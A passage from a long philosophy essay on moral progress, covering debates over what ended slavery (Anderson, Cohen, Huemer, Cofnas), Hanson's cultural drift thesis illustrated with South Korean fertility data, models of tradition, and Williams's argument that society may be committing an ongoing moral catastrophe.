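She also argues that the usual methods of moral philosophy settled little in the American debate. Abolitionists appealed to the Golden Rule, but a slaveholder could reply that he treated his slaves as he would want a master to treat him if he were a slave. He might add that a judge would not like to go to prison either, but still sends thieves there. Asking him to imagine changing places with a slave had the same weakness, because he could imagine living contentedly in a slave cabin.

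Philosophers also recommend reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts general principles and particular judgments until they agree. Anderson found that this method did not clearly favour the abolitionists. Many white people on both sides shared assumptions about race, obedience and the authority of the Bible, and a slaveholder could reconcile slavery with them quite well. Some slaveholders' views would therefore have counted as correct if coherence were the only standard.

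Anderson argues that contention worked better, by which she means that people at the bottom both complain about the rules and make it hard for the powerful to carry on as usual. In the French Caribbean and the American South, repeated escapes and sabotage forced the authorities to look at what masters were doing, and the authorities conceded rights such as free Saturday afternoons and a way to complain formally about abuse. Slaves who fought in wars made it hard to claim that slaves were unfit for freedom. Black abolitionists also changed the aim of the campaign by demanding equal rights, whereas many white abolitionists pitied slaves and wanted to protect them.

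Anderson compares contention to the blind trials that keep medical researchers from seeing what they hope to see. Her claim is fairly modest, since reducing bias makes a conclusion more trustworthy but doesn't guarantee that it is true. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a strike or a rebellion gives the powerful a reason to concede rather than taking away their chance to cheat, as a blind trial does with researchers. A planter may therefore grant free Saturdays to avoid a riot without learning anything about justice.

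Tam doubts that the account fits the campaign against the British slave trade, one of Anderson's main examples. Between 1787 and 1807 the campaigners gathered a vast number of signatures, and families boycotted sugar and rum. Nearly all of these people were white Britons. Slaves had also rebelled throughout history, so their resistance cannot by itself explain why the breakthrough came in those twenty years. Tam thinks the British public had long known that slavery was evil but treated the trade as necessary for a prosperous nation. The campaigners succeeded by making the trade a matter of national shame.

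If Tam is right, British abolition resembles Gerry Mackie's account of the end of foot-binding, in which many people had privately disliked the practice but gone along with it. She adds that people follow such norms partly because they feel they owe it to their group, even when nobody would punish them for breaking them. But her account may separate honour from morality too sharply, because the campaigners could hardly have shamed Britons over the slave trade unless Britons already thought it shameful to treat people that way.

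### Jamaica's experiment with free labour

Emancipation tested what abolitionists and planters had predicted freed people would do. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) treats emancipation in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as experiments in living. Many abolitionists shared Adam Smith's view that slave labour is the most expensive kind, because a person who cannot own anything has no reason to work hard. They expected freed people in Jamaica to stay on the sugar estates and produce more for wages, while planters predicted idleness and ruin.

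Both sides were thinking of Haiti, where enslaved people had overthrown their masters in a revolution that began in 1791. According to *A New System of Restraint* (Booth, 2023), abolitionists, British officials and free Jamaicans saw that revolution as a bloody catastrophe and agreed that emancipation in Jamaica should be orderly.

Parliament set the terms without asking the people it was freeing. The law reclassified them as apprentices from 1834 and provided £20 million, more than a third of the government's annual budget, to compensate the slave owners. *Damon’s Case and the Meaning of British Antislavery* describes how the new apprentices imagined that this money had bought their freedom. To make up the rest of the owners' loss, former field slaves had to work 40.5 hours a week without pay. The scheme was due to last until 1840, but opposition in Britain and the colonies ended it in 1838.

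Sugar output then fell to roughly half its level in the last decade of slavery. Many freed people worked on the estates for only part of the week, and many women left the cane fields. Families grew food on small plots and sold what they did not eat. Planters responded by charging them rent for the cottages and gardens they had used as slaves, hoping to force them back to full-time work. Thousands of families moved instead to new villages on land they had bought.

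White observers, including many abolitionists, took the fall in output and the shorter hours as signs that freed people could not handle freedom. As Tam explains, Anderson thinks this judgment was biased. Slavery had left freed people poor and exhausted, so it was reasonable for them to grow food before sugar, recover from their injuries and spend time with their families. White Americans and Europeans admired a man who was his own boss, but they called freed people lazy for trying to live that way.

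The two groups judged abolition by different measures. The planters had correctly predicted that free people would produce less sugar than slaves, but freed people did run their own lives, often under laws designed to stop them. Because an experiment in living can appear to succeed or fail depending on who chooses the measure, Anderson wants everyone affected to take part in designing and interpreting it.

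These experiments tested the defences of slavery better than they tested whether slavery is wrong. If freed Jamaicans had gone hungry, planters would have claimed vindication, but few people today would conclude that slavery had been acceptable. Most of us would look for another cause of the hunger, or say that people have a right to freedom even when it makes them poorer.

Anderson finds the same struggle in the other two countries. Haiti's revolutionary leader, Toussaint Louverture, used soldiers to keep former slaves on the plantations, while the former slaves insisted on small farms. In the American South, freed people refused to work in gangs, and many families came to farm separate plots for a share of the crop. She argues that former slaves in all three places won more freedom than white abolitionists would have given them because of moral argument alone, and partly corrected racist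 beliefs about what they could do.

Critics complain that she draws general conclusions about moral knowledge from very few cases. All three countries had plantation economies and emerged from the same Atlantic trade. Her stronger claim, that the powerful rarely listen until the oppressed disrupt their lives, also does not fit some other reforms well. Animals and small children cannot organise, yet many countries have laws to protect them, and Cofnas notes that concern for animals has grown worldwide. Contention by those affected may be the best way to correct moral mistakes when they can speak, but it can't be the only way.

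### Whether slavery's injustice helped to end it

If slavery ended partly because it was wrong, a moral fact helps to explain a historical event. The American philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in 1977 that moral facts never explain what anyone observes. A physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber thinks that a proton has passed, and the best explanation of her thought includes the proton. A man who turns a corner and sees children setting fire to a cat thinks that they are doing wrong. Harman said we can explain the man's thought by what he saw and how he was brought up, without supposing that the act really is wrong.

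Nicholas Sturgeon replied in 1985 that people explain events by moral facts all the time. Slavery is thousands of years old, but widespread moral opposition to it arose only in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mainly in Britain, France and North America. One explanation Sturgeon discussed is that slavery in the British and French colonies and the United States was much *worse* than earlier kinds. For slavery there to have been less wrong, it would have had to be less cruel and degrading, and then fewer people would have opposed it.

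Harman's supporters can say that people opposed slavery because it was cruel, and that its wrongness adds nothing to the explanation. But if the wrongness of slavery consists partly in its cruelty, the two explanations do not compete, just as we can explain a burn both by heat and by the motion of molecules. This reply works for people who already accept that cruelty makes a practice wrong. An error theorist can accept that slavery was cruel, along with the whole history of its abolition, and still deny that it was wrong.

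The historical premise is also doubtful. Sugar plantations in Brazil killed slaves faster than cotton plantations in the United States did, but Brazil kept slavery until 1888, longer than any other country in the Americas.

The American philosopher Joshua Cohen made a more detailed argument in 1997. He held that people have basic interests in material well-being, in directing their own lives and in having others recognise their worth, and that slavery is unjust because it violates these interests in a way that nobody could freely and reasonably accept. In his view, violating these interests also makes slavery hard to maintain. Slaves resist, so masters must spend heavily on force, and outsiders who understand the slaves' position come to oppose the system. Cohen claimed only that slavery's injustice contributed to its end, alongside other causes.

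A sceptic will ask why we need to mention injustice, since the slaves' interests and resistance seem to explain abolition. But masters also had interests, which emancipation damaged, and they resisted too. Cohen's argument requires that the slaves' interests affected events partly because they were *legitimate*. The best evidence for this is that many people with nothing to gain took the slaves' side, and justified it by saying that slaves had a just complaint and masters did not. An error theorist would reply that these people's belief in justice is enough to explain what they did.

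### Interest, economics and war

Within about two centuries, every country in the world outlawed slavery. Over the same period, many societies also gave up judicial torture, let women vote and became democracies. Huemer thinks the simplest explanation of abolition is that slavery was unjust and people came to see it. In his view, people know some moral truths by reason, much as they know mathematics, but need a long time to overcome the biases of their culture and genes.

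Huemer considers two rival explanations of abolition. The first is that it served a wartime purpose. Abraham Lincoln fought to preserve the Union, and freeing slaves in the rebel states weakened the enemy. Huemer accepts this explanation for the United States, but says it would be a remarkable coincidence if separate emergencies had ended slavery everywhere. The second is that industrial economies had less use for slaves. That would not explain the spread of women's suffrage or the decline of torture, and he doubts that each had an unrelated cause.

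Cofnas offers a single explanation that does not rely on moral facts. Most people dislike being abused, so when a group gains enough power it demands better treatment. As societies become safer and richer, people also grow more sensitive to violence and feel more sympathy for others. Harriet Beecher Stowe wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin* to awaken sympathy for slaves, and it turned many readers against slavery. Cofnas thinks people cannot detect moral truth through either self-interest or empathy. Self-interest only reflects what people want, and empathy evolved because it was advantageous to help relatives and people who might return the favour.

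Cofnas asks why, if people were perceiving a moral truth, the American revolutionaries announced that all men are created equal but kept their slaves. Elizabeth Freeman then claimed the same right for herself. Cofnas thinks this looks like each group pursuing its own interest. But we would expect this just as much if people see moral truths more easily when those truths benefit them, which is roughly Anderson's theory of bias.

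The explanations make different predictions, although they overlap.

| What ended slavery | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| People recognised that it was unjust | Very different societies reject it, related reforms spread with it, and some people oppose it at a cost to themselves |
| Its injustice provoked resistance | Slave systems need constant force, and opposition grows when outsiders learn what slaves think |
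| Self-interest and empathy | Each group demands freedom for itself first, and others join in once they feel safe and sympathetic |
| Economic change | Owners give slavery up when it stops paying, and revive it where it pays again |
| War and politics | Abolition depends on local emergencies and shows no common direction |

The economic explanation fits the best-known cases poorly. Tam reports that historians widely agree that Parliament did not end the slave trade in 1807 out of national economic interest, and most economic historians think that slavery in the American South was profitable in 1860. War and politics strongly affected when slavery ended. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, Napoleon restored it in 1802, and France abolished it again in 1848. Nazi Germany, an advanced industrial country, later forced millions of people to work, so neither industry nor moral insight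 has made slavery impossible.

Self-interest cannot explain why so many Britons signed petitions for people they would never meet, so the explanation depends largely on empathy. Cofnas may be right that empathy evolved among relatives and neighbours. But while evolution explains why people have the capacity for empathy, it does little to explain why they extended it to strangers across an ocean after centuries of not doing so. A realist could say that they had learned something about the strangers, while Cofnas could say that they had seen more pictures of slave ships, and both may be describing the same event.

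Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, argues that Cofnas's debunking explanation has a gap. There does seem to be a gap in its assumption that self-interest has nothing to do with moral truth. If the right rules are those that everyone affected could accept, as Anderson believes, then a slave who acts on her interest in freedom provides evidence about which rules are right. Debunking the belief that slavery is wrong therefore requires a view about what wrongness would be.

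Other critics attack Huemer's evidence. In *Explaining historical moral convergence*, Hopster argues that the historical record fits the absence of mind-independent moral truths better than their discovery. As Cofnas describes Hopster's view, trade, communication and shared experiences such as the world wars have drawn societies towards a common outlook, which is liberal partly by accident. Sauer, in *Moral Teleology*, denies that there was any convergence to explain, because he thinks societies have always agreed on basic values. He still believes in moral progress, but thinks it consists of better institutions. His view is hard to apply to slavery unless one says that slaveholding societies already valued freedom and fairness but limited who could have them.

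Cofnas concludes that worldwide agreement alone supports neither side, since both can predict it. That seems right, so how the change happened is more useful evidence.

### Discovery, change of attitude or shift of power

Different people stopped supporting slavery for different reasons. After Southern planters lost the Civil War, many of their states passed laws that forced freed people back to work, which suggests that the planters had lost power but kept their values. Caribbean planters accepted compensation when slavery was abolished. John Newton, a former slave trader, may have discovered something about what slavery was like that enslaved people already knew.

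British abolition is the best candidate for the correction of a mistaken value, because the public gave up something that still benefited them. People boycotted sugar, and their government spent an enormous sum on compensation. The money wrongly went to slaveholders, which suggests that Parliament took property rights more seriously than the rights of the people it was freeing. In the United States, abolitionism also led some people to question related customs, and the women's movement grew partly out of it. Such questioning would be expected if people had grasped a principle. An expressivist could describe the same change as a new attitude and, like Blackburn, call it an improvement.

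Philosophers also disagree about whether ideas or circumstances did more to end slavery. Moody-Adams stresses ideas, and in *Making Space for Justice* she describes movements such as abolitionism as sources of moral inquiry as well as political action. *The dynamics of moral progress* argues against her that changes in social, economic and epistemic conditions did most to drive abolition, although beliefs and institutions changed together. The second view helps to explain the timing, because the arguments of 1787 could not have spread so quickly without cheap printing and a literate public.

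An appraiser relativist, who judges by today's standards, can condemn slavery in Aristotle's Athens. An agent relativist must judge a slave society by its own standards, which depend on who counts as a member. In 1860 about a third of the people in the American slave states were slaves. Their society never agreed that slavery was acceptable if they count as members, and a relativist who excludes them lets the masters decide whose opinion matters.

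An agent relativist can also condemn slaveholders who broke their own principles, as Freeman's case showed Massachusetts slaveholders had done. But no relativist can say that abolitionists discovered something that had been true all along, though many abolitionists thought they had.

*Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (Anderson, 2023) proposes a way to judge moral changes such as abolition without assuming that our present values are right. Under this proposal, we should trust a change more if it came about because people reduced their biases or learned from experiments in living. The proposal isn't completely neutral, because someone has to decide what counts as a bias, and a slaveholder would deny that ignoring his slaves' opinions was one.

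Anderson's test still distinguishes cases that agreement alone cannot. Suppose that slaveholding powers had conquered the world in the nineteenth century and taught every free child that slavery is just. Their descendants could now cite a worldwide consensus among free people, reached over two centuries, as evidence that they were right. Anderson would ask how they had reached it and whether anyone had let the slaves speak.

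## Falling birth rates and the claim that modern values are drifting

The American economist Robin Hanson argues that the shared values of the modern world have been drifting for over a century and that falling birth rates are the clearest sign of it. He thinks we may hold values that will do their worst damage far in the future. Enslaved people could tell anyone who listened what was wrong with slavery, but if the worst damage from a value held today comes in two hundred years, most of its victims are not yet alive to complain.

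### The argument for cultural drift

In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson uses "culture" for the norms that people find hard to change on their own. A woman can try a new phone by herself, but she can't change the age at which people in her city expect to marry. He calls a norm adaptive if it helps the group that follows it to last and grow. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Human beings owe their success to copying one another. They did not have to understand why a custom worked, because groups with bad customs tended to disappear and groups with better ones replaced them.
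2. This process keeps customs adaptive only if there are many different cultures, if the bad ones fail fairly often, and if neither the customs nor the surroundings change too fast.
3. Three hundred years ago these conditions held. There were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, which resisted change and often faced war, famine and epidemics.
4. The conditions no longer hold. A few hundred national cultures absorbed the peasant ones, and the world's elites now largely share a single culture. Cultures hardly ever die, the world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and people admire activists who change norms for reasons unrelated to whether a group will last.
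5. Shared norms have therefore probably been drifting away from adaptive ones.

Hanson compares this to driving. A driver can stay on the road by watching it and steering promptly, but will sooner or later leave it if he goes too fast with loose steering. Hanson exempts technology and business methods, which people can easily vary and which still improve quickly. He thinks drift is most plausible for fertility, but also suspects it in rising mental illness and drug addiction. He uses "drift" to cover both random change and a possible return to the habits of our foraging ancestors, with more leisure and travel and less religion, war and childbearing.

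The claim that selection used to correct bad customs is open to question. Foot-binding lasted about a thousand years and slavery several thousand, even though many cultures were competing. Both may have been adaptive in Hanson's sense, in which case selection did not prevent a great deal of misery. Groups could also abandon harmful customs without dying out, as the Fore's neighbours did when they stopped eating kuru victims.

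### How slowly a population shrinks

The total fertility rate is the number of children the average woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates. A population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself without immigration. ABC Color's *Corea del Sur acumula dos años de alza en natalidad* (2026) contrasts this threshold with South Korea's rate, the only one below 1 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. South Korea's rate fell from 1.24 in 2015 to a record low of 0.72 in 2023. It rose to 0.799 in 2025, with 254,341 births and 362,968 deaths, according to KOSIS, the country's official statistics database. The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026) reports a rate of 0.9 for the third quarter of 2026. Japan's health ministry reported a rate of 1.15 for 2024.

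At a fertility rate of 0.8, each generation is about 38 per cent (0.8 / 2.1) of the size of the one before. At Japan's rate it is about 55 per cent. The total population falls much more slowly at first, because the larger, older generations are still alive. The table assumes three generations alive at once, no migration, and no deaths before old age.

| | Children | Parents | Grandparents | Total |
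|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall in births | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| One generation later | 381 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,381 |
| Two generations later | 145 | 381 | 1,000 | 1,526 |
| Three generations later | 55 | 145 | 381 | 581 |

After one generation, the country has 62 per cent fewer children but only 21 per cent fewer people. South Korea is at an early stage of this pattern. Figures in KBS World's *Démographie : le déclin se poursuit malgré la hausse des naissances* imply that the number of people under 18 fell by about 3.4 per cent in 2025, while the whole population fell by about 0.2 per cent. The fertility rate dropped below replacement level in the early 1980s, but deaths did not outnumber births until 2020.

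Anyone can read the birth figures, so this harm is easier to see than a slight rise in deaths in a small village. But it takes time for the effects to appear and for people to work out which value, if any, is responsible. Most of the harm will fall on people who are now young or not yet born. CNA's *South Korea's birthrate, the world's lowest, rises again* reports that the public pension fund is projected to run out by 2071, and that the central bank expects potential growth to fall from about 2 per cent a year to 0.6 per cent by the late 2040s.

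### Which value could be responsible

South Koreans still value children. In a 2024 government survey, their ideal number of children averaged 1.89, more than twice the number they were having. Some people are therefore already worse off, because they would like a second child and won't have one.

The changes in values that Hanson describes in *Old Folks See Culture Change* may help explain falling birth rates. In his lifetime, people have come to expect parents to give each child far more attention and young people to spend longer preparing for a career. They also tend to see marriage as something to do after establishing themselves, whereas earlier couples married first and built a life together. A couple in Seoul might want two children as much as their grandparents did, but think they should finish their education and buy a flat first. They might be 38 by then, and they may also think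 they should pay for years of private tuition for each child.

Spending on tuition resembles foot-binding as Gerry Mackie described it. A family that spends less may put its own child at a disadvantage, even if every family would be happier if they all spent less. In that case, nobody's fundamental values need be wrong. Hume's view would be harder to defend if the couple understood all this and still ranked one child's exam results above having a second child. Even then, it is hard to see why their ranking would be a mistake rather than a preference.

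Many critics prefer an economic explanation for low fertility. Housing is expensive, contraception is reliable, and a woman who leaves a well-paid job to raise children gives up more than her grandmother did. Hanson answers that people copy whatever brings status, and that the signs of status have drifted. The high birth rates of the Amish in the United States and the Haredim, strictly observant Jews who are numerous in Israel, give him some support, because both groups face many of the same prices as neighbors who have fewer children. But Amish children usually leave school at about fourteen, so their parents do not face the same costs. Values and prices are hard to separate because people's values influence what they think a child needs.

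Critics also object that the decline is too recent to result from centuries of weakening selection. Birth rates rose in many rich countries after the Second World War, when they were already growing more alike. Hanson replies that all such trends fluctuate, while the movement towards one world culture is unmistakable over centuries. That may be true of culture, but his reply makes the link with fertility difficult to test, because any fall in births can be counted as drift and any rise as a fluctuation.

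In South Korea, for example, births had risen for 27 months in a row by September 2026. Jihye Lee (2026), in *Demographic Decomposition of the Recent Rebound in Live Births and Its Implications*, separated changes in the number of women from changes in how many children they had. Of about 16,300 additional births in 2025, about 9,100 came from higher fertility among women aged 35 to 39 and 4,700 from higher fertility among those aged 30 to 34. Growth in the number of women in their early thirties added about 2,300. Couples were also holding weddings they had put off during the pandemic.

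A change in values may have contributed, since more people now say they want children after marrying. But Lee thinks it is too early to call this a lasting reversal. The number of women aged 15 to 49 fell from 12.8 million in 2015 to 10.8 million in 2025, so births could fall again even if each woman has slightly more children. A rate of 0.9 is also still less than half the replacement rate.

### Projecting the trend over centuries

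Hanson expects the world's population and economy to peak and then decline, and innovation to almost stop. The Amish and the Haredim have been doubling every twenty years. A group that keeps this up grows about a thousandfold in two centuries, so half a million people would become 500 million. He thinks such groups could take over the world much as Christians took over the Roman Empire. Once rich and peaceful, they would form a new world culture, and their values would begin to drift too.

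Many things could interrupt two centuries of doubling. A commenter on *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* suggests that as these groups grow, some members will rediscover liberal values and split off. Farmland may also become too expensive for the Amish way of life. Hanson says he called his forecast a straightforward projection because it is naive. He thinks it is more likely than any other *specific* scenario, but not very likely. This is a fair reply, but the most likely of many scenarios can still be improbable, which weakens his case for alarm.

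The claim that fewer people would mean less innovation is also uncertain. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a largely sympathetic essay, points out that Hanson relies on a mathematical model by the economist Charles Jones, who said his results were not a forecast. It also quotes Robert Boyd, a founder of the study of cultural evolution, who thinks that scientific institutions have made progress depend less on population size than it did when new ideas came from villagers tinkering. Hanson thinks Boyd does not know the relevant economics, but he accepts that machines could keep innovation going if human-level AI became affordable soon enough, though this would not stop values from drifting.

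### When it pays to copy one's ancestors

Hanson believes that the values of past centuries worked because selection had tested them. Whether that is a reason to keep them depends on how much conditions have changed since. Nunn (2022) explains this in *On the Dynamics of Human Behavior* with a simple model that he and Paola Giuliano adapted from the anthropologist Alan Rogers.

Suppose that each villager decides once in a lifetime whether to grow rice or millet. Rice does better in a wet climate and millet in a dry one. The right crop is worth 10 to the villager and the wrong one −10. The model makes these further assumptions:

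- In each generation there is some chance, Δ, of a shock. After a shock the climate is equally likely to be wet or dry, whatever it was before.
- Traditionalists copy the crop of a randomly chosen person from the previous generation, which costs them nothing.
- Everyone else ignores tradition and pays a cost, say 4, to find out what the climate is. They always choose correctly, so they end up with 10 − 4, or 6.
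- Children take after their parents in this respect, and people who do better have more children.

If nearly everyone investigates, a traditionalist does very well, because the person he copies was probably right and he saves the cost. So the number of traditionalists grows. But as it grows, they increasingly copy other traditionalists, whose information may be several generations old. The two types eventually do equally well, and the share of traditionalists settles at

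(4 − 10Δ) / (4 × (1 − Δ)).

If the chance of a shock is 10 per cent, this comes to 3 / 3.6, so 83 per cent of the village follows tradition. If the chance is 30 per cent, only 36 per cent does. At 40 per cent or more, nobody does, because old information is wrong too often to be worth using, even if it took no effort to get.

Following tradition can therefore be a sensible way to make decisions, and people can benefit from it without knowing why. In much of Latin America, cooks who knew nothing about niacin kept up the custom of boiling maize with limestone or ash. Nunn explains that this helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, a disease people get from living mainly on maize.

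But the model gives only weak support to tradition. Once the shares have settled, traditionalists and investigators both get 6, the same as everyone would get if the whole village investigated. Copying also makes people slow to respond when the climate changes. Suppose that nine-tenths of the villagers are traditionalists and the climate turns permanently dry. In each generation, a tenth of those who would still have grown rice switch to millet. The share still growing rice after *n* generations is 0.9ⁿ, which falls to a half after about 6.6 generations, or roughly 165 years if a generation is 25 years. An outdated value could last as long if people gave it up at the same rate.

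Real values can change much faster than this, because people also copy their contemporaries. People in Tinghsien gave up foot-binding in about twenty years. The model leaves out this kind of copying, which is the kind that worries Hanson. He thinks people take their values from whoever has prestige at the moment. The model also assumes that anyone who takes the trouble to look for the right answer will find it. That is reasonable for growing rice and millet but much less so for raising a child.

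Giuliano and Nunn (2021), in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, looked for evidence that unstable conditions weaken tradition. They used tree rings, ice cores and similar records to estimate the climate where people's ancestors had lived for each 20-year generation between 500 and 1900, then measured how much it varied between generations. In surveys, people whose ancestors had lived with more variable climates attached less importance to tradition. Customs such as polygamy and cousin marriage had also lasted less well in countries with more variable ancestral climates.

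Giuliano and Nunn also compared people who now live in the same place. Among the children of immigrants to the United States, those whose families came from less stable climates were less likely to marry someone of the same ancestry or speak the family's language at home. Among Indigenous people in the United States and Canada, those whose ancestors had lived in more variable climates were less likely to speak their traditional language.

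These results may be less solid than they seem. In a replication with the same title, Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024) compared the published descriptions of the tests with the computer code and found several major inconsistencies. For example, Giuliano and Nunn wrote that they had used people's mother tongue to identify their ancestors, but the survey had asked which language people normally spoke at home. An immigrant who had given up her parents' language would therefore be assigned the wrong ancestors, those of her new neighbours. Giuliano and Nunn published a correction that dealt with some of the problems. When Bertoli and colleagues made the code match the text as far as they could, they found a "more nuanced" relationship between climate and tradition.

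Even if the relationship holds, it concerns how much people value tradition, not whether their traditions are good. The model also poses a problem for Hanson, because if the world now changes much faster than it did in 1700, the customs that suited peasants then are a poor guide for their descendants. Having eight children made more sense when several were likely to die and the rest worked on the farm. Hanson may be right that nobody has tested the new values, but nobody has tested the old ones in present conditions either.

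### Survival as a standard of correctness

The Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known defence of morals that people inherit without understanding. In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), he argued that nobody designed the rules about property, honesty and contracts that make large-scale trade possible, and that these rules spread because the groups that followed them became richer and more numerous, often by attracting outsiders. Hayek thought intellectuals who reject any rule they can't justify are dangerous because they may abolish something on which millions of lives depend. Persuading the maize cooks to stop using limestone would have done similar harm on a smaller scale.

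This is a good reason to be careful about abolishing old rules, but it does not show that the rules are right. Hayek acknowledged this, remarking that cockroaches have also survived for a long time. His argument also does little to support recent norms. If Hanson is right that selection among cultures has nearly stopped, nobody can defend a norm from 1970 by saying it has outlasted its rivals.

Sharon Street's evolutionary argument in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) also shows why a value can survive without being right. People who felt a strong duty to their own children left more surviving children than those who didn't, whether or not there was any such duty. Street compares relying on evolution for our values to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which might arrive, but only by luck.

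Street was writing mainly about biological evolution, but the same reasoning applies to competition between cultures. A group that thinks large families are a duty will tend to outnumber one that doesn't, even if there is no such duty. Hayek can accept this, because he claimed only that inherited morals support large populations. But realists who treat the survival of a value as evidence of its truth would have to explain why the values that help groups grow should also be true.

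Values can spread without anyone having children, and the Shakers are the clearest example. They are a Christian sect that came to America from England in 1774 and requires celibacy, so they have always relied on converts and adopted children. They had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century. In recent years, the last active community, at Sabbathday Lake in Maine, has had two or three. A biologist would call celibacy maladaptive, yet the sect has lasted about 250 years. Values can also die out while the people who held them live on, as the defence of slavery mostly did.

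If the Shakers disappear, that will not show that they were wrong to value celibacy. They knew that celibate people don't have babies, so they made no mistake about means. They wanted to live without sin, and their lack of descendants does not show that they failed. They may have been wrong to think that sex was sinful, but then they would have been just as wrong with ten million converts. Nor does it show they were wrong that humanity would end if everybody lived as they did, since society would also collapse if everybody became a violinist, and it is not a mistake to play the violin.

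If a value leads the people who hold it to die out, that counts against the value only for those who want what would be lost. Hanson mostly argues this way. He says maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who hopes to achieve something through their distant descendants needs those descendants to exist. Hume could agree, since this is advice about how to get what one already wants. If a woman wants to live well, treat the people around her decently and leave the distant future to others, the argument gives her no reason to change.

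Hanson asks people to look at their culture from the outside. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* objects that, from the outside, the Amish replacing everyone else would be selection working properly. Hanson says this would be bad because we would lose liberal values, innovation and the things our civilization has made, but he values these because he belongs to the culture that produced them. Hanson agreed, replying that Romans who loved their culture should have wanted to save it from the Christians, and that the outside view is meant to make people notice the threat.

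The reply clears up the logic but leaves a practical problem. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* suggests that modern values may be maladaptive because people want to protect them from selection. People could address this by giving up values they care about less to save those they care about more. They might, for example, accept shorter careers or less ambitious schooling if this made it easier to have children. But if a culture could last only by denying women a choice about having children, many people would rather it kept its present values and lasted two centuries than gave them up and lasted twenty.

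Hanson also notes that drift is hard to detect because people whose deepest values have changed no longer want to change them back, whereas they can correct a false belief by learning more. Someone who has come to care more about her career than about having a family will probably see this as progress, while her grandmother would have seen the opposite change as progress. Each can explain why the other is mistaken, and the birth rate doesn't show which of them is right.

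Friedrich Nietzsche had a similar fear a century before Hanson, but he judged values by a different standard. In the sixth section of the preface to *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), he called for a critique of the worth of moral values themselves. He suggested that the person everyone calls good might be a symptom of decline, and that morality might be a drug that lets people live now at the future's expense. Their lives might be more comfortable and less dangerous, but also pettier. Morality would then be to blame if human beings never became as powerful and splendid as they could have been.

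Like Nietzsche, Hanson suspects that comfortable people are using up something their descendants will need. But Hanson worries about whether there will be enough descendants, whereas Nietzsche worried about what they would be like. A nation of ten billion contented, fertile and unremarkable people would pass Hanson's test, but Nietzsche would have considered it a catastrophe. He might have preferred a small city that produced a few great artists and then vanished. Each test presupposes values that a parent in Seoul who wants one happy child need not accept.

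## Williams's argument that we are making a serious moral mistake now

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Evan Williams (2015) argues that our society, meaning the liberal West and especially the United States, is probably doing something terrible. (He is not the Williams who wrote about Lewis's proof.) Unlike Hanson, who thinks he knows roughly which modern values have gone wrong, Williams does not claim to know what we are doing wrong.

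For Williams, wrongdoing amounts to a moral catastrophe when it meets three conditions:

- It is serious. If it harms people, the harm is closer to death or slavery than to an insult.
- It happens on a large scale. A single wrongful execution is a tragedy but not a catastrophe in this sense.
- Many people share responsibility for it. Americans who owned no slaves but bought slave-grown cotton share the blame for slavery, and so does anyone who opposed it less actively than they should have.

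Williams writes for moral realists and assumes that people can do great wrong without knowing it. He imagines a Nazi whose warped experience of life led him to believe sincerely that he was improving the human condition. Sincerity might reduce the punishment this man deserves, but Williams thinks his life was still a moral disaster. Williams also thinks it matters little whether the underlying error is moral or factual. Someone who favours genocide because he thinks it a just punishment for rejecting Jesus is taking part in the same catastrophe as someone who favours it because he believes that Jews are plotting against civilization.

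This makes Williams's conclusion easier to establish but less of a threat to Hume's view. If we are doing something terrible only because we are wrong about what hens feel, our fundamental values may be sound.

### The argument from past societies

Williams doubts that anyone can name a society before ours that did not oppress people for their race, sex or religion, fight needless wars, exploit foreigners or torture prisoners. Slavery is the most familiar example. Yet many of the people responsible thought well of themselves. The Romans considered themselves civilized because they had given up human sacrifice, yet they still crucified people and owned slaves. They had made real progress but could not see how much remained. Williams argues that we are in much the same position, so we probably have grave blind spots too. He calls this the inductive worry. He admits that he is not a historian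 and that his view of how wrongdoers saw themselves is largely an impression.

One reply is that moral progress has made us unlike our predecessors, since we have elections, widespread literacy and far more information. Williams accepts that some generation may eventually get everything right, but he expects its parents to have got nearly everything right. His own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted, so he doubts that ours is that generation. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks moral progress is finished, but it is weaker against someone who thinks we still make mistakes but none as bad as slavery.

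Critics can also object that we draw up the list of past wrongs using our own values, which are the ones in question. If those values are unreliable, so is the evidence that earlier societies went wrong. Williams can reply that if we are mostly right about the past, the induction has its evidence, and if we are badly wrong, we already hold seriously mistaken views, although they may not be causing a catastrophe. Some of the list also does not depend on our values alone, because enslaved people complained about slavery at the time.

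Relativists deny that we and the Romans share a standard that both of us could fail to meet. *The Emotional Construction of Morals*, by the philosopher Jesse Prinz, defends the view that moral beliefs are part of a tribe's mythology, according to an essay in The Philosopher. An expressivist can accept more of Williams's argument, at least for values that we would give up if we improved.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog defended Williams in a post that borrows his title, *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*. In 2025 a commenter on the post took relativism further and said that an evil nobody perceives does not exist. But that claim would apply only to evils that the victims themselves do not perceive.

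### The argument from many possible mistakes

Williams's other argument does not rely on history. He lists practices that might be wronging about a million people a year, or doing something comparably bad:

- The United States has about a million abortions a year, which would be a catastrophe if a fetus has the same right to life as an adult.
- Americans slaughter about a hundred million pigs a year. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a person, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, this is as bad as killing a million people.
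- At least one and a half million American prisoners would be free if the country imprisoned people at the rate of Britain, Canada or Mexico.
- More than 800,000 American couples divorce each year, which would be a grave wrong if keeping a solemn promise matters as much as not harming people.

Few people worry about all of these. Suppose that a woman considers 15 such practices and is 95 per cent confident that each one is not catastrophic. If the possible errors are independent, so that learning about one would tell her nothing about the others, her confidence in all 15 practices together should be

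0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46.

So she should think it slightly more likely than not that at least one of them is catastrophic, even though she is confident about each.

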